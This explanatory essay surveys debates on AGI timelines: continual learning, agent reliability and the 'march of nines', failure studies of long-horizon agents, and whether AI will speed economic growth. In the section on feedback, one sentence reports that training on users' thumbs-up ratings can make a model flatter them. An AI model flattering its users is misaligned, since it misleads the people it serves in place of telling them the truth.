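| Regular fine-tuning | Skills and habits, in the weights | Often some older knowledge, and the details of particular events |
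| RL on practice problems the model sets itself | Skill at whatever the problems test | Whatever the model cannot turn into a problem with a checkable answer |

By early 2026 several models had contexts of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Mowshowitz called Patel's trouble with essays a "Skill Issue" and suggested using that space to start each session with a selection of Patel's earlier rewrites. The suggestion would probably teach a model Patel's style, though someone would still have to choose the examples.

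Written memory fails in a different way. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, replaces a long session with a summary, and Patel found that it would then undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz proposed recording the reason in a comment in the code, as programmers do. That works if someone realises in advance that the reason will matter. Models can also give their notes too much weight. *When Memories Get Good* describes a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, that always brought up an irrelevant one.

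Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle store skills that notes can't describe. But it also causes the forgetting that Sutton's lab is trying to prevent. Developers reduce it by mixing old data with the new, or by using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. They are fine for changing recipes, but turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take far too many.

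Karpathy thought people do something like fine-tuning in their sleep, when the brain moves part of the day's experience into long-term storage. He imagined a model reviewing what had happened, writing its own training material about it and storing the result in a small set of weights for each user. The difficulty is that a model's reflections vary too little. A model asked ten times to think about a book chapter gives nearly the same answer each time, just as ChatGPT tells the same three or so jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse.

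The last remedy would have a model turn a user's general comments into training exercises. If a user said its clips were dull, the model would create exercises with checkable answers and train on them. Patel thought this sounded really hard and doubted that it would work across different kinds of tasks and feedback.

### 0.07 bits and 320 kilobytes

Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, offered Karpathy a calculation that might explain why models seem most intelligent in the middle of a session. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the space available in the weights is

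(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

As the model reads, it also fills a working memory called the KV cache, which lets it refer back to earlier tokens. For each token, Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes each in every one of its 80 layers:

80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 320 kilobytes per token.

That is about 2.6 million bits, or about 35 million times as much as in the weights. Karpathy agreed that the difference mattered. He called what a model knows from training a "hazy recollection", like someone's memory of a book they read a year ago, whereas the model can consult anything in its context directly. A model asked about a book from memory gives roughly right answers, and does much better when the chapter is in its context.

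However, the calculation compares storage space, not learning. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The model computes the rest of the 320 kilobytes from the text and its own weights, and could recompute it at any time. The context therefore holds at most 17 bits of new information per token. If the weights are full, the gap is then about 230-fold.

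The figure of 0.07 bits is an average over a huge amount of text, much of it repetitive or worthless, so it doesn't limit what a model can learn from one example. Karpathy himself said that a model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. Training can therefore store a particular experience in the weights quickly. The hard part is storing the useful lesson without damaging what the weights already hold.

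A company can't simply keep an employee's session open for years, because the context would take up too much memory. With Llama 3's design, a million tokens of context would fill about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Karpathy expected better designs to allow very long contexts, but he thought models would also need some way to move knowledge into their weights.

### Whether the problem is feedback

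Patel had already made his argument to Douglas and Bricken in May. He told them that a person who fails at a maths problem often learns from noticing where they got stuck. Bricken replied that this works only with feedback. As a student, he would get lost in a proof until a teaching assistant showed him where he had gone wrong. He thought people forget how much of this kind of help they get, such as homework broken into easy steps and weekly meetings with a manager.

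Douglas told Patel that models would probably become incredible at the podcast's tasks if someone built an RL feedback loop for them. But users had no way to say "No, not like that" and have a server train the model on the correction. Other obvious feedback signals are misleading. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings can make a model flatter them. When Claude's code is 90% right, Douglas sometimes closes the suggestion and pastes in the part he wants, and a system that counted this as a rejection would wrongly treat mostly correct code as bad.

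He expected learning on the job to begin within a year or two and thought the obstacles were more social than technical. Patel was unconvinced, because nobody at his company had vetoed anything. Douglas also conceded there was no evidence that models could learn as quickly as people. Bricken thought size might partly explain this, because larger models learn from fewer examples and a very large model has about 2 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 30 to 300 trillion connections in the brain.

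This last concession matters more than the missing button, because if a model needs a thousand corrections where a person needs ten, a small podcast could never supply enough, even with a perfect way to send them.

Ryan Greenblatt considered slow learning and poor self-checking to be differences of degree. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as much. He concluded that if AI could learn as efficiently as the best human learners with a similar amount of computation, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. He thought companies would more likely get there by using more data, practice tasks and computing power than by matching human efficiency, and that AI would then automate AI research before it learned on the job as well as a person.

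Kokotajlo expects the same order. In *AI 2027*, the company fine-tunes its model every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. In mid-2027, a better method that AI researchers help to find replaces this clumsy one. In his replies to Patel, he moved the dates back but kept the sequence.

Patel attacked this idea in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He compared it to a businessman losing money on every sale and planning to make it up in volume. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. He also thought the companies revealed their own doubts by paying to train models on Excel and web browsers, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things for themselves.

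Kokotajlo answered that the AIs would only have to speed up ordinary research. If 5 to 15 years of work remained at the normal pace, they might finish it in one to three. Mathematical results from 2026 partly support him, since models that do not learn on the job have solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But finding a new learning algorithm also takes experiments, so his answer depends on how far AI researchers can get without more chips.

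### Sutskever's two students

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Ilya Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem with models was that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

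He used this to explain why a model with excellent test scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that developers choose RL tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. If a model also generalises poorly, high scores are weak evidence of how well it will do other work.

A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. Sutskever attributed this to a reliable inner sense of how well the lesson is going, which he likened to the value function in reinforcement learning. Evolution could explain some of people's advantage over AI in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed, but it is a weaker explanation for maths and programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, not just more built-in knowledge.

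People's ability to learn suggests that a better method exists, but it doesn't show how long finding one will take. Sutskever said he had ideas about what that method was but could not discuss them. He also raised the possibility that neurons do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to match.

He also said that a human being is not an AGI by the usual definition, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. His company might therefore release something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, that would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the job.

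### When copies share what they learn

Patel expected enormous change later for the same reason he doubted quick change. Copies of a model could merge what each had learned, which people can't do. One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and Patel thought it might become a superintelligence fairly quickly, even without better algorithms. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but found it hard to say how rapid, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

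In his December essay Patel described how this might work, using a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs, and a central model would then train on what they had learned. Patel expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal but the millionth would rarely encounter anything new. He also expected rival companies to copy any breakthrough, and thought learning would improve gradually, reaching human level in another 5 to 10 years.

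Kokotajlo pointed out that pooling experience across copies of an AI could help even if each copy learns slowly. Suppose a person needs 180 days to learn a job and an AI needs a thousand times as much experience. Ten thousand copies working at once would gather that experience in 18 days. He made an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

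Patel's best example suggests that the exception covers a lot of ordinary work. At a dinner, a biologist said that her job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepared its slides, and that the next small task would need its own training. Ten thousand copies in other laboratories could teach a model what macrophages generally look like, but not her laboratory's habits, so pooling makes up for slow learning only where workplaces have something in common.

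### Notes improve, weights stay frozen

Anthropic's researchers were optimistic about continual learning at the start of 2026. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei had said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year.

Google researchers had proposed two designs that change weights during use. Titans attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module updates itself when it receives unexpected input. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly, so that new information doesn't have to erase old information. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models probably just forget a little less.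 People still had to prepare the models' training data, and Google had not tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings.

Commercial products relied on written memory instead. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the retailer Rakuten cut first-pass errors by 97% with agents that remember past mistakes, and that Wisedocs checked documents 30% faster. These are customers' own figures, from a page promoting the product, and both cases involve recurring mistakes that are easy to describe in a note. One customer credits the feature with putting "continuous learning into production at scale". Patel had predicted in December that a company would release something under that name in 2026, well before models could learn as people do.

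Tests designed to measure such learning found less of it. *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) covers six fields, including software, disease outbreaks and strategic games. The tasks in each field share a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's strategy, that a model can discover only through experience, not from its training. This separates learning from existing ability, because a model that remembers nothing won't improve as it does more tasks, however capable it is. The benchmark found that agents often read too much into what they had just seen. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) put eleven versions of leading models through a long, fixed series of tasks with their weights frozen, and concluded that continual learning remained a key challenge.

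These results count against Douglas's prediction, at least for agents that depend on notes. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games doesn't contradict them, because those games don't require carrying lessons from one task to the next for months, as a job does. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) has since tested machine-learning research, the case that matters most for Kokotajlo's forecast. It gives agents a sequence of projects and measures whether earlier projects affect how they begin later ones, what they try and how well they finish.

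Companies also have a reason not to update a model's weights after release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January that if a model keeps learning, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

### How long a new paradigm might take

If notes and fine-tuning are not enough, AGI may need a new kind of model. Scott Alexander argued in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that this would not necessarily put it far off. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. In a common version, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is

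T / (T + t).

In 2026, the transformer was nine years old. The chance of waiting more than three years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that one arrives by 2029 is 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dated to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

By the same formula, the first kind of advance doesn't have a 50% chance of happening until 2035, and the second kind not until 2042. Those dates are close to Karpathy's estimate of a decade and Erdil's of 2045, so the argument counts against the view that AGI is remote but gives little support to a forecast of 2027. It also holds only if the next big advance is the one AGI needs. Alexander thinks the dates are, if anything, too late, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them.

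Alexander also expected companies to adopt a new design quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power needed now exists. As long as language models keep improving, companies have little reason to switch. If progress stalled, he thought, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had until one worked. That is plausible if one of those ideas is nearly ready, but Sutton's lab may need a couple of years just to solve the forgetting problem.

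## Andrej Karpathy's case that agents need a decade

Executives at OpenAI, Salesforce and other companies had said that 2025 would be "the year of agents", as Holmes (2025) recalls in *A Reality Check on Agents*. Karpathy had answered that it would be the decade of agents. When Patel asked him why in October 2025, Karpathy said he used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive, but he was thinking of an agent that a company would take on like an employee or an intern. He said nobody would give today's agents such a job because "they just don't work", and he expected the remaining problems to take about ten years to solve.

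Patel titled the episode "AGI is still a decade away", which is a different claim from Karpathy's that agents need a decade. Karpathy said he still used OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. That definition includes physical work, and he called leaving it out a major concession because he guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy was work someone could do from home. By his definition, a digital intern could arrive well before AGI. Yet he later accepted the title's claim, writing on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

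The definition of an agent matters just as much. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard the interview. He agreed that human replacements able to learn continually would not arrive that year, but pointed out that coding agents had already become really good at using tools. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade "seems like an eternity" for agents, but found it less strange if Karpathy's agent had to be more or less an AGI.

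The press reported Karpathy's decade as a forecast for both agents and AGI. In Fortune, *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) applied it only to agents. A day later, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025), also in Fortune, reported that AGI was "at least" a decade away, although Karpathy had said "about" a decade. It also quoted a chief executive who thought that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

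In a post quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Karpathy called his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic compared with "AI deniers and skeptics". Mowshowitz noted that this implies the partygoers expected AGI in only a year or two. By then, even the *AI 2027* forecasters expected it later than that. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was about 2032, compared with Karpathy's date of roughly 2035.

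### An average of intuitions

Karpathy said agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not operate a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. Patel said he could list faults too, but had no idea whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy replied that he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

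Karpathy did not estimate how long any one of the faults he listed would take to fix, so nobody can use progress on them to check his ten-year estimate. His experience of failed predictions is evidence against the shortest timelines. But Mowshowitz replied that although specific forecasts of AGI within three years had failed, AI had progressed far more since 2018 than most people expected.

From about 2013, researchers trained agents to play Atari games, and OpenAI joined in. Karpathy thought this was a misstep because he wanted something like an accountant and could not see how games would lead to one. His own web-page agent, built without a language model, also came too early. People "kept trying to get the full thing too early", he said, and some parts might still be missing. Mowshowitz agreed about the past but thought that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to follow quickly.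 The failures of the 2010s can't show whether the groundwork was complete by 2025.

Karpathy also expected the next ten years to resemble the last ten. He had rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. With algorithms developed over the following 33 years, he halved its error rate, but further gains required ten times as much data and more computing power. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms must all improve together. The experiment shows what produced past progress, but it doesn't show how fast AI will improve in the future. Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect 2025–2035 to look like 2015–2025, because investment was now so much larger and AI was already speeding up AI research.

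### The march of nines

Many of Karpathy's intuitions come from Tesla, where he led work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. Carnegie Mellon University already had a truck that drove itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project, took him on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. More than ten years later, he still didn't consider it finished.

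Karpathy used the phrase "march of nines" to explain why agents would take a decade. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability; 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each further nine takes about as much work as the last, though the visible improvement shrinks. He thought the team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. At the same pace, an agent that works 90% of the time would take about seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. Karpathy did not make this calculation, but the result is close to his estimate of a decade. The calculation assumes that an agent doing an intern's job needs five nines, though few human interns are that reliable, and that companies will work on agents no faster than Tesla worked on cars.

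Reliability matters more in long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing *N* steps is *p* to the power *N*:

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | About 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which gives the longest task a model can complete with success rate *s*:

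H = ln s / ln p.

The paper also draws an optimistic conclusion from this arithmetic, which people usually cite as bad news for agents. Improving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which takes about 14 months at METR's recent rate of 4.3 months per doubling. That is well under Tesla's 20 to 30 months, although METR's tasks are tidier than the work in a real job.

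### Whether errors multiply

The table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Errors are not independent if some runs go better than others. If half of an agent's runs are perfect and the other half succeed at 98% of steps, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent completes 57% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 models. The agents had to send requests to simulated online services, either for one small task or for a chain of up to 20. They passed 93% of the single tasks and 74% of the 20-task chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Across the 20-task chains, the pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the single-task rates would predict.

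Part of that gap may come from how the chains are built. Few of the tasks depend on earlier ones, and a typical successful run on a 20-task chain needed only 14 requests, so agents could evidently skip some of the work. The failures are more informative, since in 77% of them the agent did all the work correctly and then made a mistake in delivering the final answer. That kind of error can happen only once per job, however many steps come before it.

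The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Its alternative is that runs seem either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

The second assumption matters as much. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes, does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the agents later saw evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

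They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Once the agent believed it had asked the right person, a higher success rate at each step would hardly have helped, but checking whether the message had reached Turner would have. Because Wang and colleagues studied only failures, their figures don't show how often agents recover.

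Agents can complete very long tasks when someone can divide them up. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, an agent can average only about one error per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this by breaking a task into the smallest possible steps and giving each agent just one, but few interns have jobs that could be broken down this way in advance.

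### Cars and code

Patel doubted that self-driving was a good guide. He said a human driver makes a serious mistake perhaps once in seven years, and people don't hold software to that standard. Karpathy answered that they should, at least for software the public relies on, because one error could leak millions of people's personal details. Patel then added, in support of Karpathy's point, that AI writes code so fast that it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. A thousand copies working at human speed would do so in under three days.

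Still, errors do far more harm in some jobs than in others, and Karpathy exempted casual "vibe coding", in which a person lets the model write a program from a loose description. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that how serious errors are explains much of where agents work and where they don't. If the march of nines determines how fast agents spread, they should therefore reach different jobs years apart.

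Software also allows retries, whereas a car can't attempt a junction five times and keep the best result. An agent with a 37% chance of completing a job has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, which is the same chance it would have in one attempt with an extra nine of reliability at each step. Picking out the good attempt is possible with many programs, but much harder with something like a business plan.

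Patel also objected that language models already have the common sense that self-driving teams spent years trying to build. Karpathy doubted this, because models still had many gaps. Patel added that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy fully agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." This makes self-driving a weaker guide to when agents will arrive, since part of what held cars back was the cost of building and running them. Karpathy thought law, insurance and public attitudes would still slow agents down.

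### Eight thousand lines by hand

Karpathy's most direct evidence came from his own work. That week he had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish. According to Gizmodo, it lets anyone train a chatbot within hours for as little as $100. Karpathy, who coined the term "vibe coding", had written nearly all of it by hand, using AI mainly to complete lines he had started. He had tried coding agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful".

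Karpathy told Patel, for example, that he had written his own code for sharing results among the eight chips used in training, and that the models kept trying to replace it with the standard PyTorch component most programmers use. They also added unnecessary safeguards and used outdated functions. They did help with routine code and with translating one part into Rust, a language he knew less well. He had a working Python version of that part and tests to check the translation against.

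Patel pointed out that *AI 2027* depends most on models being able to write new kinds of code, which seemed to be what they were worst at. Karpathy agreed and said this was why his timelines were longer.

Nanochat may have been unusual code. Karpathy suggested that it might be too far from what the models had trained on, and Mowshowitz presumed that Karpathy's problems were "unusually hostile" and his standards very high. Some programmers on Hacker News were unconvinced. One joked that everything they worked on must be too far from the training data, and another said that this was true of everything except to-do lists and practice problems. A few attempts by one expert can't show how common the problem was.

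The example also fits the march of nines poorly. The models made the same mistake repeatedly because they had misunderstood the project, rather than failing one time in a hundred, so retries would not have helped much either. Sholto Douglas had described this kind of limit five months earlier, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Patel reminded him that in 2024 he had blamed agents' weakness on missing nines of reliability, and Douglas said that this was "probably not what's limiting them". He now blamed a lack of context and the scope of the task, because agents struggled with changes across many files and with loosely defined problems that required exploration. Trenton Bricken, who was in the same interview, still thought the missing nines were the problem.

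If Douglas was right, agents could improve quickly wherever someone narrowed the task and supplied good feedback. Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents by December, and in March 2026 he tried this on nanochat's training code. His "autoresearch" program let an agent change the code, train a small model for about five minutes and keep the change only if the model's score improved. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to VentureBeat, the improvements together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

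The code was only 630 lines long, and the agent had a single number to improve. Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older set of methods for tuning AI systems automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

The result shows that agents could improve the kind of code they had failed at five months earlier, but it doesn't show that they could have designed it. METR (2026) looked for original ideas in a similar public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Four of the contest's 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents found a setting that the program had been ignoring for months, which no one had noticed. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, though it considered them similar to a random sample of recent human contributions.

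## Why AI has not changed the economy faster

Karpathy told Patel that he had looked for an effect of AI in the figures for economic growth and had not found one. One possible reason is that economic diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and jobs, is slow. The other is that the models still can't do most of the work.

If AI progress stopped today, revenue and productivity would still rise for years if slow adoption is the problem, because firms would keep finding uses for existing models. If the models are the problem, both would soon level off. Bricken's claim that today's methods could automate white-collar work is close to the first prediction, and Patel's reply to him is close to the second.

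As a rough calculation, suppose a company's revenue follows its models' abilities after a fixed delay and has been growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's did from 2023 to 2025. If the models stopped improving, revenue would still grow tenfold with a one-year delay, about 3.2-fold with a six-month delay, and by only a fifth with a one-month delay.

### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI would be adopted slowly. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they organised and trained their workers.

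Narayanan and Kapoor think there are separate limits on how fast AI methods can improve, how fast developers can turn them into products and how fast people can adopt those products. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, so the number of users is a poor measure of the economic effect.

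Amodei described a much shorter delay when he returned to Patel's programme in early 2026. He thought that models' capabilities and their use across the economy were both growing at fast exponential rates, with use lagging behind. His example was Claude Code, which a developer can install as easily at a large company as at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt each new product many months earlier. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to be convinced it is worth perhaps $50 million, and someone has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

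This is good evidence that slow adoption is real, because the model and the task are the same and only the customer differs. But it suggests a delay of months, whereas electricity took decades.

Amodei also used the delay to explain why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power. He had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, but thought trillions of dollars in revenue might not follow for another year or two, or even five. Companies have to reserve data centers a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power and earned only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

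Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. He said the geniuses could start their own firms if existing ones didn't want them. Amodei pointed out that the geniuses might also arrive a year later than expected, which would be just as ruinous. Amodei's caution makes sense whether adoption is slow or AGI is late, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

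### Easier than hiring a person

Patel had already called diffusion lag "cope", a comforting excuse, in the December 2025 essay that Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that a human-level AI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AIs had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could copy an AI that had already proved itself as many times as they liked. Patel borrowed the researcher Steven Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants, who find a place in an economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them.

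Patel added that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He put the labs' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, since Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $9 billion a year by then, but it was still large enough to support his argument.

When Patel put the argument to Amodei, they agreed about the present. Amodei didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI" and said everyone in the room would know if it were. Patel accepted that adoption would cause a slight slowdown. They disagreed about how long firms would take to use a human-level AI once it existed.

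Erdil was closer to Patel on this question. He told Patel that firms already know how to train new employees, and that even in a difficult job a new employee takes perhaps six months to become productive. Today's AI spreads more slowly because firms have to rearrange their work around it, which they might not have to do for an AI that could fully replace a worker.

Erdil argues that slow adoption is partly a result of missing capability. If an AI can do only 80% of a job, the firm has to decide who does the rest, who checks the results and how to combine the work. If it can do the whole job, the firm can leave its organisation as it is. The spread of electricity is therefore a better guide to how today's models will spread than to how AGI would.

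Karpathy would look for the first signs of automation in call centres, where calls are short, tasks repeat and the worker deals with one customer and one database. Even there, he expected AI to handle only about 80% of calls, while people took the rest and each supervised about five AIs. He would also wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because companies might rehire some of the staff they had replaced. Patel said there was evidence that this was already happening. Slow adoption can't explain the rehiring, because these companies had adopted AI and then found they still needed people.

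However, employment figures can be misleading. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, but their numbers have grown even though computers are now very good at reading images. Karpathy attributed this to how messy the job is. Patel suggested that when AI does 99% of a job, the people who do the last 1% become extremely valuable, so their wages rise until AI can do that too, and then collapse. He was speculating, and Karpathy doubted that this explained radiology, but if Patel is right, a healthy job market is not good evidence that AI is far from replacing its workers.

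### Growth of 30% a year

Erdil and Besiroglu gave some of the latest dates for AGI but expect it to make the economy grow by 30% a year or more. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%. They think growth is slow today mainly because machines can't easily replace people, and the number of people grows slowly.

Erdil illustrated this with elasticities, which measure how strongly output responds to each input. He put them at about 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital, so that, with technology unchanged,

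output ∝ labour^0.6 × capital^0.3.

Ten times as much labour then gives about four times the output, and ten times as much labour and capital gives about eight times. China grew by 10% a year largely by accumulating capital and adopting existing technology, without a comparable increase in its workforce. AI would allow both labour and capital to grow quickly, and wealthier economies could also spend more on research.

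Besiroglu had a quicker way to estimate the speed. By some estimates, one of Nvidia's H100 chips, which costs about $30,000, does roughly as much computation per second as a human brain. If it could run software as good as a brain's, it might earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in four to seven months. Besiroglu concluded that the economy might double in about a year. But this assumes that AI workers still earn human wages after their numbers have multiplied, and that factories can supply ever more chips at the same price. The calculation is good evidence that growth could be far above 3%, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 30% from 100%.

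One argument for why AI will take a long time to change the economy is that a new technology needs other things, called complementary inputs, before it is useful. Edison spent a long time finding a good filament for the light bulb, but American homes had no electricity in 1880, so he also had to build power stations and run power lines to houses before people could use the bulb. Similarly, nobody 20 years ago had a design for the solar panels of 2025, because manufacturers learned how to improve panels by making them.

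Patel suggested that AIs could avoid waiting for the rest of the economy by building a "Shenzhen of robot factories" in the desert, which might grow by 10,000% a year while businesses like McDonald's carried on as before. Erdil found this more plausible than an intelligence explosion based on software alone. But he pointed out that chipmaking relies on suppliers all over the world, and that AIs could get those supplies much more efficiently by trading with the existing economy than by rebuilding it.

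Erdil also expects AI to need data that only widespread use can provide, because many skills have no source of training data comparable to the internet's text. ChatGPT's users already supply some of this data when they pick the better of two answers. If future abilities depend on this kind of feedback from many workplaces, slow adoption would also slow the models' improvement.

Patel relayed the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that the sectors AI improves least would hold back the rest. Erdil wanted numbers, starting with the size of those sectors. He added that if AI took over remote work first, software engineers could move into physical jobs, and output would rise there too. He considered regulation the strongest objection and thought it reasonable to give a 10 to 20% chance that countries would coordinate well enough to prevent explosive growth.

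The two men also rely on bottlenecks when they argue against a software-only intelligence explosion. Besiroglu said this was consistent with their own scenario, in which AI, chips, factories and data all expand together. Such an expansion requires AI to do physical work as well as office work. If robots lag far behind, people will remain a bottleneck in much of the economy, and growth could stay well below 30% even after AI can do every remote job.

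### Or 2%, as before

Karpathy expected GDP growth to stay at about 2%. He told Patel that computers and mobile phones changed daily life but did not change the rate of GDP growth. The first iPhone had no App Store, and later improvements came so gradually that their effects blended into the existing trend. He regarded AI as a new kind of computing and expected its effects to blend in the same way.

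Patel objected that AGI would be different because it is "labor itself". He compared it to adding 10 billion people to the planet, many of whom would start companies and invent things. Karpathy answered that computers had replaced labour too, by taking over information processing that had once been people's jobs.

Patel drew a stronger argument from the history of growth. The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate from about 0.2% to 2%, and Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades when they had many capable people and little capital. Karpathy was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump, as if someone would open a box and find a mind that could do anything. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution had also been gradual. No single invention stood out as crucial in 1770, yet growth became ten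 times faster.

Gradual progress can therefore end in faster growth, and Karpathy's examples don't rule that out. When computers took over calculation, people moved to work that computers couldn't do, and that work limited how fast the economy could grow. Karpathy expects AI to keep failing at some tasks, and if it does, the same thing should happen again. Patel was talking about an AI that could replace a person completely, which would leave no such work. Their predictions were partly about different technologies. Karpathy said he was willing to be convinced.

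### Revenue as a yardstick

Both sides were willing to treat revenue as evidence. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind if OpenAI earned far more. Patel asked about $100 billion, which he said would count as reaching AGI under OpenAI's contract. Besiroglu gave that about a 40% chance and said it wouldn't change his view much. He would need to see something like $500 billion.

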